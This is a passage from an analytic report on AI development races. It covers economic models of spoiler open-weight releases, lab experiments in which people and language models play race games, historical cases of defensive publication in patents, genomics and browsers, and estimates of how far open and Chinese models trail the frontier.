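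A rule that requires full openness can make it impossible for the developer to keep its customer, so the developer no longer charges a low fee to attract heavy use. The customer may then do less to adapt the model. Xu and colleagues find that the public loses if this early harm outweighs the later benefit of easier switching. The problem can disappear if customers can transfer their experience to another model. A subsidy for using AI can also fail, because the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less.

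Mladenovic and colleagues discuss a milder policy, the European Union AI Act's exemption of open developers from some of its requirements. The exemption saves these developers money that they can spend on research, which raises H in the model. It changes the decision only of developers for whom H was slightly below G, so it may lead a trailing developer to release its model without changing the leader's decision.

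### Carrying the patent inequality over to AI

Lichtman and colleagues found that a trailing firm in a patent race should publish if

v > p × (1 − α) × x.

The original work was written with patents in mind, so applying its inequality to AI is an extrapolation. In the inequality, x is the prize for finishing first, p is the trailing developer's chance of winning it, α is the share of the prize that remains after a release, and v is everything the developer earns because of the release, including extra sales of complements.

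If the prize is profit from selling AI, the price model gives an estimate of α. A free model that lowers the leader's price from $6 to $2 leaves a third of the prize. With a prize of 90 and a 10% chance of winning, the trailing developer gives up 0.1 × 60 = 6 on average by releasing its model, so it should release if v is above 6. With a 30% chance, v would have to be above 18.

AI differs from the patent example because a release can also change p. The condition for releasing then becomes

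v > p × x − q × α × x,

where q is the chance of winning after the release. If help from outsiders raises the chance from 10% to 14%, v has to exceed only 9 − 4.2 = 4.8. If rivals learn more than the developer does and its chance falls to 5%, v has to exceed 7.5. Mladenovic and colleagues' comparison of H with G is mostly about this change in position, while the price model is about α. A developer that wants to know whether to release its model needs both.

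The extrapolation gives a very different result when the prize is a decisive lead. A state whose AI could break into its rivals' military networks would keep that ability even if anyone could download a weaker model. α is then close to 1, and the release destroys almost none of the prize. The right side of the original inequality is close to zero, so a trailing developer may still release its model for prestige or to sell computing power, but doing so can't deny the leader a decisive lead.

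α would fall if the released model were good enough to help other states defend themselves, and if they had the chips to run it. A trailing developer is unlikely to have such a model when leads are growing quickly. A release could also bring in new competitors. A government that had given up on catching up might start spending again if its researchers could begin with a nearly current model. Low prices for AI would deter a company from doing this much more than a government that wants military power.

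Some competitors also value the leader's loss for its own sake. A company may worry that a richer rival will outbid it for chips and staff, and a state may regard its rival's strength as a threat. Let θ be the value that the trailing competitor places on each $1 the leader loses. With two competitors, the leader's average loss is (1 − p) × (1 − α) × x. The trailing competitor should therefore release its model if

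v + θ × (1 − p) × (1 − α) × x > p × (1 − α) × x.

Suppose v is zero, so the competitor earns nothing from the release. If α is below 1, the condition becomes θ > p / (1 − p), and the size of the prize no longer matters. A competitor with a 10% chance of winning should release if it values each $1 of the leader's loss at more than 11 cents. The threshold is 2 cents with a 2% chance and 67 cents with a 40% chance, so a competitor that is almost certain to lose needs very little hostility to make a spoiler release worthwhile. If α is 1, the leader loses nothing, so the competitor has no reason to release, however hostile it is.

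Several trailing competitors may all want the leader to earn less. Each would then prefer that one of the others release its model, so that it could benefit from the leader's loss and still have its own model to sell.

### The effect on safety and on outsiders

A smaller prize gives developers less reason to rush, but a release may also put more developers close to the leader. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) analyzes this trade-off for developers who promptly publish their code and research. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and the leader's margin shrinks. The leader may then lose first place if it spends six more months on a safety mechanism or accepts one that makes its AI run a hundred times slower.

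Bostrom also saw advantages. A small group is less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI if many developers are closely matched. As in the race models, developers who expect a share of the benefits even if they lose have less reason to cut corners on safety. He regarded the lost opportunity to pause as an important drawback of publishing code and research, but he called his analysis tentative.

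In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that complete openness would slow the race. His model covers the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but in a catastrophe all the laboratories would lose what they have. In his main example, three competing laboratories get through the period in 18 months. If each published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would take 69 months, the same time as if they had chosen their pace together.

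Real releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what others publish. A release by one trailing developer is even further from the ideal, because the leader publishes nothing. It could still slow the race in Gan's model by making the prize smaller. If releases removed two-thirds of the prize, as in the price example, the competitive pressure to speed up would halve. Gan calculates that halving the pressure would make the period last 29 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The 75% is assumed from a published scenario, so the comparison matters more than either number.

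By the same formula, the number of laboratories would have to rise from three to nine to cancel the benefit of the smaller prize and make the pressure on each as strong as it was originally. But Gan's model treats all laboratories as equally advanced, so it can't represent Bostrom's case, in which the leader has a margin it could use for safety and loses it.

Bostrom also pointed out that a policy of openness is a credible promise to share only if the developer can't reverse it. Publishing weights meets this condition because nobody can recall the copies. For the same reason, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can't withdraw the model, whereas it could shut down a closed service.

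The developer also bears little of any harm that follows. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a private laboratory that subtracts only a share of the harm from its profit. If a release earns the laboratory 5 and causes harm of 40, of which it bears 5%, it still gains 3 and releases the model. The laboratory also ignores most of the benefits to others, so it will keep a harmless model closed if it would lose 1 by releasing it, even if customers would have saved 50.

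Keeping a model closed does not always protect the public. Commey compares well-funded attackers, who can steal a model or find a substitute, with defenders, who have fewer ways to get one. In his main example, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a model or substitute, and defenders take 1.43. After one year without a release, 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have one. Releasing the model then would give access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so it would help a larger share of defenders. But it would also reach unskilled attackers who had no other way to get a comparable model, and they could do enough harm to outweigh that advantage. Commey finds that either releasing or withholding can be best, depending on the assumptions.

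A developer can also give selected defenders the model before it releases the weights. This gives them a head start only if they finish their preparations before the release and before attackers find a substitute. With Commey's figure for attackers, defenders who need six months on average would finish in time about half the time if the release came after six months. However, a developer that wants to hurt a rival has a reason not to wait, because the rival can charge its full price until the release.

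## Experiments: how people and AI models behave in race games

The models above assume that a trailing competitor knows its chances and acts on them. Economists have tested parts of this assumption by paying people to race each other for small prizes. An experimenter can put the same person ahead in one race and behind in the next, so any difference in behavior comes from the position. Among real AI companies, the leader may behave differently simply because it is a better company.

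### When followers give up

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 two-player races. The first player to reach 16 points of knowledge won 20 units of money, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players bought at least one point, each got an extra point, which represents what rivals learn from each other. Players who reached 16 in the same round split the prize, and losers still paid for the points they had bought.

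Every participant played ten races. Some races started level, and others started with one player two or four points ahead. In equilibrium, level players both buy two points every round. Once the gap is two or more, the follower stops buying and the leader buys points cheaply, one at a time.

In the longer races, tied players bought an average of 1.65 points a round, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. In the shorter races, where players started with at least eight points, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. This order was expected, but followers still bought far more than zero. The amount they bought depended on how far behind they were.

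| Follower's gap | Bought nothing | Bought one point | Bought two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 points | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 points | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Followers gave up later than the equilibrium implies, but at gaps of five or more they bought nothing about 94% of the time. Chasing rarely worked, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. It was also wasteful. In long races that began with a two-point gap, pairs earned 20% less than they could have together, while equilibrium play would have wasted nothing. Participants came closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session, so some of the chasing was probably due to inexperience, which an AI company can't overcome by running ten practice races.

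Players also bought more in the round after both had received the extra point. Kassab and Xie take this as a sign that learning from a rival encourages investment. But the extra point appears only when both players invest, and players who invested in one round probably tended to invest in the next anyway.

*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) studied races with many prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the game determine whether the rivals keep competing or one gains a lasting lead. Participants responded much less to these changes than the theory predicted, and in most versions of the game one player gained a lasting lead.

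Investment was again highest when the players were close. Breitmoser and colleagues found that this had little to do with a wish to beat the rival. They could explain it with a model of players who want money but make mistakes, and who less often make the mistakes that lose them more money.

Kassab and Xie summarize two older experiments that complicate these findings. In 2002, Zizzo tested the Harris and Vickers model of a race with luck and found that leaders invested no more than followers. In 2005, Silipo let players do their research together if they chose. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than unequal ones, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This is discouraging for an agreement to restrain AI development, because such an agreement would matter most near the end of the race.

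### Cutting the reward for drawing level

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports the closest test of the earlier argument that a free model could push tied companies further ahead and discourage the ones behind them. Pairs of players, mostly students in Zurich, paid for a chance to move up one technological step. The player ahead earned 200 points a round and the one behind earned nothing. When the players were level, each earned 100 points in one version of the game and nothing in the other, as if in a price war.

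In the first experiment, 86 participants decided how much to invest if they started level and how much if they started one step behind. The table shows how their investment changed when the reward for being level fell from 100 to zero.

| Starting position | Game likely to last many rounds | Game likely to end after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Level | +35% | +28% |
| One step behind | −20% | −42% |

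The followers' drop was smaller in long games, probably because they could hope to draw level and then take the lead. In a second experiment, with 118 participants and 50 rounds, the more advanced player in each pair reached an average of 13.5 steps without the reward for being level and 11.7 with it. The pairs also spent less time level.

These results support the argument about free models. However, the leader's 200 points never changed, so the experiment can't show what a leader does when a free model cuts the leader's income.

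### Speed against safety

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the earlier SAFE and UNSAFE race. 340 people recruited through the website Prolific completed the experiment. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them 1 step forward, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. UNSAFE also earned more within the round. Two SAFE players got 1 unit each and two UNSAFE players got 2 each. When one player chose UNSAFE and the other SAFE, the UNSAFE player got 2.4 and the SAFE player got 0.6.

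From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2. If the two players tied, each won 50. A winner, but not a loser, could then lose everything, including their earnings from the rounds. The experimenters set a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and a winner's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen UNSAFE. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen UNSAFE in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk.

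In this game, a winner-take-all prize gives players a strong incentive to take a small risk. Take a nine-round race at the 90% level. Two players who always choose SAFE tie and get 50 + 9 = 59 each. If one of them switches to UNSAFE for a single round, that player finishes half a step ahead and earns 100 + 8 + 2.4 = 110.4, with a 10% risk of losing it all, for an average of about 99. If each player got 50 regardless of who won, the same switch would average only (50 + 10.4) × 0.9, or about 54, which is less than the 59 from always choosing SAFE. Fernández Domingos and Han used the same prize rule throughout, so they didn't test whether a prize for second place makes people more careful.

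Participants chose UNSAFE about 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Before the study, the experimenters had wrongly predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They also measured each participant's willingness to gamble, which didn't predict UNSAFE choices.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor. After a rival chose UNSAFE, the odds that a participant would do the same more than doubled, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to a 70% one. Earlier rounds influence both players, so the rival's move may not have caused the participant's, but the correlation fits the worry that one careless developer makes others careless.

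The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen SAFE, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to UNSAFE. This result was barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The experimenters looked for it only after their planned tests had found nothing. The rules also encouraged followers to gamble, because a player who stayed behind couldn't lose its earnings.

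### Language models in the same game

A larger team that included both experimenters then had AI models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the participants in the first study. Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

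The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table shows how often each chose UNSAFE. (The human figures leave out the first round.)

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
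| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 had the sharpest response, choosing UNSAFE almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

People's moves varied much more than one model's did across repeated runs. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The human participants produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. A researcher simulating an AI race might conclude that developers are reckless if the simulation used Gemini, or cautious if it used GPT-5-nano.

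The wording of the instructions could affect models' choices more than the game itself. Pham and colleagues told some models how much appetite for risk the company's executive had. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time in all three. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, although it nearly always increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. These results don't isolate the effect of adding competitors, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

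It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The seven main models may have understood the game much better.

### Sabotage and publication

In the games described so far, players could beat a rival only by going faster. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) also let participants sabotage each other. Both effort and sabotage rose with the difference between the winner's pay and the loser's. Contest theory implies this result, because the gain from sabotage, like the gain from effort, is proportional to that difference.

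Participants sabotaged less when the experimenters called the action "sabotage". Communication could also reduce sabotage when the participants and the person setting the prizes agreed on similar pay for everyone.

Sabotage is the closest laboratory counterpart to a spoiler release, but the incentives differ. A saboteur leaves the prize intact and hopes to win it, so a larger prize makes sabotage more attractive. Publishing a model destroys part of the prize, so a developer that still has a chance of winning has more to lose when the prize is larger. What the act is called might also affect behavior differently, since a company can call a spoiler release "openness".

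We found no experiments in which a trailing player could publish its progress. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* describes a field experiment in computational biology that compared disclosing unfinished work with disclosing only finished work. Early disclosure steered people toward improving existing work, but the experiment compared disclosure rules, so it can't show when a competitor would choose to publish. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) studied a contest with a public scoreboard. In theory, seeing the scores can lead contestants to make fewer attempts, and the results largely supported this. But a scoreboard only shows who is ahead and doesn't give rivals any work to copy.

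Kassab and Xie's race would be easy to adapt so that a follower could publish its points, which would cut the prize from 20 units to 10 and earn the follower a small payment. By the inequality of Lichtman and colleagues, a follower with a 5% chance of winning should publish for any payment above 0.5 units. In the original experiment, however, most followers who were two points behind kept buying as many points as they could. If they did so because they overrated their chances, they would probably also publish too rarely.

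### From a £2 prize to a frontier company

Experiments like these show the direction of an effect better than its size. Aghion and colleagues changed only the reward for being level, so they can be confident that this caused the change in investment. But AI companies wouldn't necessarily invest 35% more in the same situation.

A player in Kassab and Xie's experiment could lose only about one Canadian dollar in a race, so chasing a leader they couldn't catch cost them little. A company that stands to lose billions has a much stronger reason to work out its chances, and more time to do so than the two minutes Prolific participants had for each decision. This suggests that companies would quit sooner than the participants did. But a government that fears a rival's decisive lead might keep racing almost regardless of its losses.

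Players also knew their rival's exact position, whereas an AI company might not realize that it is far behind. Companies can change the rules by merging, lobbying or publishing.

Finally, the participants weren't executives or officials. Those in Zurich were mostly students, and the Prolific group had an average age of 28. People who run frontier AI companies have chosen to enter the race, so they may be less willing to quit than people who signed up for a 20-minute study. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so one unusually bold executive could change how the others behave, and we can't tell how likely that is from an average over 340 people.

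## Records from other industries: patents, genomics and software

Companies have raced each other for decades with far more at stake than a £2 prize, and patent records cover many of these races. The records help show how much a loser keeps, and whether losers publish their work to make the winner's prize less valuable.

### What the loser of a patent race keeps

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office, and Bell got the patent. A patent application now usually stays secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims of the firm that applied second. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) searched more than four million examiners' documents for such rejections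 and found that 10% to 11% of US patents were in races of this kind.

About 67% of the losers still got a patent, though a narrower one, because two firms working on the same problem rarely make exactly the same invention. For example, two makers of heart devices claimed ways of detecting cardiac events. Both got patents, but the firm that applied eight months later had to give up part of what it had claimed. In slides for a 2019 talk, Thompson and Kuhn contrasted the "Winner Takes All" of theory with "Winner Takes More" in practice.

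To measure the value of winning a patent race, one study compared pairs of patent applications filed within six months of each other, where chance events such as a lawyer's illness could decide which came first. Winners did 14% more follow-on research, judging by their later patents. Winning had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profit, since large firms enter many races and win about half of them.

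These figures don't give a value for W, because a narrow patent may be worth very little. The data also leave out firms that never applied for a patent, including those that quit first, as followers do in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, and those that published their work to block a rival.

### Did trailing firms publish more after 2013?

A change in US law provides a more direct test of whether trailing firms publish to block leaders' patents. The America Invents Act's first-to-file rule, which covers applications made from March 16, 2013, gives a trailing firm longer to block a patent by publishing.

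*Strategic Scientific Disclosure* compares the behavior of 821 US companies in 2008–2010 and 2013–2015, across 462 classes of technology. A company counted as a laggard in a class if it was still filing patents there, but the class's share of its patents was in the bottom quarter among firms active in that class. For example, IBM was a laggard in airplanes and helicopters, which made up 0.004% of its patents, while Boeing, at 9.4%, was not.

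This definition measures how much a company specializes in a field, not whether it is behind in a race. A large company could be a laggard and still own more patents in the class than a small specialist. The results were similar when the researchers counted patents instead of shares, but neither measure shows that a company and its rival were working on the same invention.

After the change, companies filed fewer patents in their laggard classes. The study's simplest estimate is that the share of years in which a company filed nothing in such a class rose from about 52% to 66%. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because a class counted as laggard only if the company had filed there at least once between 2008 and 2010, and some of those filings must have been one-offs.

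Companies also published 2.5% more scientific papers in fields related to their laggard classes, relative to their other fields. The average company published 38 papers a year, so the increase would have been about one paper a year even if all of them had been in laggard fields. Among companies with few foreign patents, the increase was 8% to 9%. This supports the idea that the law caused the increase, because other countries already gave patents to the first to file, so companies that patented widely abroad had less to adjust to.

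The evidence for blocking is that, among rivals' rejected applications, the share that examiners rejected for lack of novelty rose by 1.2 percentage points and the share rejected as obvious rose by 5 points. Successful blocking would have this effect, but the study doesn't show that examiners were citing the laggards' papers. Researchers could check, because examiners name the earlier work on which they base a novelty rejection. The extra papers could also have a more innocent explanation, since a company that has given up on patenting in a field has less reason to stop its scientists from publishing.

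The law may also have changed less than its wording suggests. Thompson and Kuhn note that between 2000 and 2005, applicants tried to prove an earlier date of invention for only 0.6% of the patents issued, so in practice the first to file had nearly always won.

### Asking the companies

For *Defensive Publishing*, Henkel and Pangerl (2008) interviewed patent experts at 37 companies, most of them large and German, in 2005 and 2006. Of these companies, 26 (70%) published some inventions to stop others from patenting them. The share of inventions they published this way ranged from less than 1% to 35%, with a median between 6% and 10%.

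Most of these companies wanted to remain free to use a minor invention that wasn't worth the cost of a patent. Some didn't want competitors to read about it. Two posted descriptions on notice boards at their factory gates and had a notary confirm the date. Other interviewees mentioned a journal in Kyrgyz and a small Danish magazine for farmers as places to publish. Under European rules, even an obscure publication can prevent others from patenting an invention, and few competitors are likely to see it.

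Henkel and Pangerl also asked 36 of the company experts whether a trailing firm might publish to catch up in a patent race. None knew of a case, and 26 dismissed the idea as very theoretical. The most common objection was that a firm rarely knows how far along its rival is. Many also said that a firm with a partial result would do better to patent it.

This is a problem for the theory, because European law already gave patents to the first to file, which made Germany a good place for trailing firms to publish against leaders. The interviewees may have been reluctant to admit to such tactics, and the sample was small. But their answers, together with the increase of only 2.5% in the American study, suggest that blocking a winner is at most a minor reason for companies to publish.

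The best-documented program of defensive publication was run by IBM, a market leader, and is described in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings, 2012). In 1956 IBM settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents to anyone who applied. Two years later it started a bulletin for publishing inventions it had decided not to patent. It published 119 in 1958 and 4,229 in 1990, by which time it was patenting only one in five of the inventions its researchers reported. IBM cut back the program when the antitrust pressure eased in the 1990s, and its patent licensing revenue rose from $30 million in 1992 to $1.5 billion in 2000.

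While antitrust law limited what IBM could do with a patent, the company had little to lose by publishing. In the inequality of Lichtman and colleagues, this corresponds to a small x, so a leader as well as a laggard loses little by publishing.

### Merck and the race for genes

Genomics provides better evidence that trailing companies publish to deny others a prize. In the early 1990s, Human Genome Sciences and Incyte were building private databases of gene fragments, short pieces of DNA from active genes, and planned to sell access. Many firms were also applying for patents on gene sequences. The drug company Merck responded by paying Washington University in St. Louis to identify fragments and put them in a public database. The project released its first data in February 1995 and had published more than 800,000 sequences by 1998. *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (Merges, 2004) cites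 an estimate that the project cost Merck several million dollars.

*Genomics in the public domain* (Eisenberg, 2000) notes that at least two firms had a significant lead over Merck, and that the firms praising the public domain in gene races are often those that are behind. But Merck needed gene data to develop drugs, not to sell, and would otherwise have had to pay whoever owned the patents. Free sequences therefore helped Merck even though its competitors could use them too.

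Merck's officials said the database would speed up research around the world. The view that Merck wanted to block patents is a reasonable inference. Eisenberg writes that Merck "may have hoped" to defeat future patents, and Merges calls this the database's "key strategic significance".

The prize was fees for access to private data and patents on genes. BioWorld reported that some observers thought Merck's plan would reduce the value of the private databases, while another doubted that Merck could catch up with companies that had been working for two years. BioCentury reported that in October 1995 Human Genome Sciences and its nonprofit partner, The Institute for Genomic Research, put 174,472 partial sequences on the internet. Pressure from Merck may have contributed, but the partners also published the collection in *Nature*, and the wish for scientific recognition could be enough to explain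 the release. None of these reports measures how much revenue the private databases lost.

Merges and Eisenberg disagree about whether publishing gene fragments protects against patents. Merges cites evaluations that found Merck's strategy helped to ease the threat from patents on fragments. Eisenberg thought it unlikely that publishing fragments would prevent patents on whole genes, and warned that it could help a rival get one. If Merck published half of a gene and a private firm already had the other half in its files, the firm could combine them and apply for a patent on the whole gene, which it couldn't have done with its half alone. More generally, Eisenberg argued that if one side publishes everything and the other keeps its data secret, the secretive side always knows at least as much.

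### The SNP Consortium

Drug companies found a way around this problem in 1999. They wanted a map of single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, which are places where people's DNA differs by one letter. SNPs can help researchers find genes that contribute to disease. Other firms had already started looking for them, and the French company Genset was reportedly applying for patents. Ten drug companies, with the Wellcome Trust and other partners, formed the SNP Consortium to put 300,000 SNPs in the public domain. The members contributed at least $45 million, and the project eventually released 1.8 million SNPs.

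Denial was a stated goal of the Consortium, which wanted the map to be "free of third-party encumbrances", meaning that nobody could charge others for using it. Sharing the cost also reduced each member's temptation to wait for another company to pay. Merck had funded its database alone, although other companies could use it for free.

The Consortium used statutory invention registrations, in which an applicant describes an invention to the patent office and gives up the right to patent it. The description counts against other people's applications from the filing date, but the public sees it only later. The Consortium could therefore block patents on a SNP before its rivals knew the Consortium had found it. It planned to publish each SNP about three months after identifying it, once it had located the SNP in the genome. Researchers who needed the data immediately had to wait or pay for a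 private collection.

The drug companies gained free use of the map, and firms that hoped to own SNPs could no longer patent those the Consortium had registered first. The available accounts don't include an estimate of what those patents would have earned. The Consortium's members still competed to develop drugs, the more valuable product, and could patent them.

### Microsoft, Netscape and the free browser

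In 1995, Netscape's Navigator was by far the most popular web browser, and Netscape charged businesses for it. Microsoft was behind in browsers but dominated operating systems with Windows. In May, Bill Gates warned his executives that Netscape's strategy could "commoditize the underlying operating system". If programs ran in a browser, customers would care less whether their computers had Windows.

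Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, and included it with Windows. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who heard the US government's antitrust case against the company, found in 1999 that Microsoft had spent more than $100 million a year developing the browser. Revenue from browser sales collapsed, and in January 1998 Netscape made Navigator free too. Computer users saved money, but Microsoft gained the most because it protected Windows. Its motive is unusually well documented because the court case made its internal messages public.

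It is hard to say how much of this Microsoft achieved by charging nothing. The company also restricted what computer makers could do to promote Navigator and made deals with internet providers to favor Internet Explorer. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly through such conduct, but did not rule against the free price.

When Netscape made its browser free, it announced that it would publish the source code of the next version. The company said it wanted outside programmers to improve the browser, and hoped that more users would bring customers to its server software and website. It may also have wanted to deny Microsoft control of the browser market, but this is an inference. Publishing the code couldn't reduce Microsoft's browser revenue, because Microsoft's browser was already free.

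The release didn't save Netscape. AOL agreed to buy the company in November 1998, and within a few years Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market. The published code did eventually help weaken Microsoft's hold on browsers, because Mozilla, the project Netscape had started, released the Firefox browser in 2004 and took back many users. That was too late for Netscape to benefit as an independent company.

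Internet Explorer was free but closed, so its users depended on Microsoft to improve it. After Microsoft had won, it released no major version between 2001 and 2006. IBM offered customers more protection when it invested in Linux, an open-source operating system that competes with Windows. Merges argues that the license made IBM's commitment credible, because nobody, including IBM, could later claim exclusive control of Linux. He interprets the investment as a way to undermine Windows.

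### Which of these methods would work in AI?

The SNP Consortium could stop others from patenting the SNPs it registered because its registrations legally barred those patents. AI has no equivalent bar, since developers can sell their models without patents. The Consortium's bar also took effect months before competitors saw what it had registered, whereas a trailing developer can't release weights and have them affect competitors before they see them.

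Merck's database could also lower the price of private data without help from patent law, just as a free AI model can lower the price of a better one. But a public copy of a gene sequence is as good as a private one, because the sequence is the same whoever finds it, while a trailing developer's model is usually worse than the leader's.

Microsoft's method depended on Windows, which put its browser on almost every new personal computer. A company that controls a popular phone operating system or office program could promote a free AI model in the same way, whether or not it published the weights. A small laboratory would have to rely on other companies to reach users.

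Like a bar on patents, a license can help keep shared work open. Linux's license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code, so a competitor can't turn Linux into a closed product. An AI developer could attach a similar condition to its weights, but it would bind only companies that used them. A leader with a better model could ignore the weights and still learn from any research published with them, just as a private gene company could add public DNA fragments to its own.

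## Observation of the AI frontier: how many developers are near the front

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nobody released a better language model for almost a year. No model since then has stayed ahead for 100 days. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted 17 leading models between February 2024, when GPT-4 lost first place, and June 2026. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks.

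Epoch ranks models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score per model. It estimates how hard each test is by comparing results from models evaluated on several tests. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Epoch counts any score above the current leader's as a change of leader, so some of these changes fall within the margin of error.

Companies stay in the lead longer than models do, because the leading company often releases the next leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for the next 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. It regained the lead with o3 in April 2025 and kept it until at least October. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's scores, shows the lead passing from one company to another 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026. Since GPT-4 lost first place, this has happened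 about once every three months.

Anthropic and OpenAI were the closest rivals in late 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which is similar to Epoch's. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index.

The number of close competitors depends on the test. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, four companies were nearly level in March 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic at 1,503 points, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481, followed by Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. Arena's points work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of the votes between the two, and its 79-point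 lead over DeepSeek means winning about 61%.

The same companies are much further apart on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of professional tax work in which a model passes a task only if it meets at least 95% of the grading standard. Anthropic's best model passed 10.8% of its attempts, Meta's 6%, xAI's 5%, OpenAI's 4.8% and Google's 3.2%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max passed none. Such a strict pass mark exaggerates differences, since a model that met 90% of the standard every time would also score zero, but customers who need a correct tax return are similarly strict.

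### How far behind the followers are

The leading closed models are American, and most of the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. The gap between closed and open models therefore overlaps heavily with the gap between the United States and China, though some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, are closed.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To judge this, Epoch repeated the calculation on many random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model has to have the higher score, the gap grows to six months.

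Epoch AI also measured the gap as 8 points on its index and found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American models since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that took first place in that period was American.

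The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which jointly estimates each model's ability and each test task's difficulty. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, at 1,260. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

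CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about two months behind. CAISI and DeepSeek had chosen different tests. On three high-school mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% in CAISI's runs, close to the American models. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI works for a government that wants to lead in AI, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

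Estimates for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, vary just as widely. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI says the model was probably the most capable open model at the time. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index to match each record-setting open model with the first closed model that scored as high.

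| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (April and May 2026) | Less than 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
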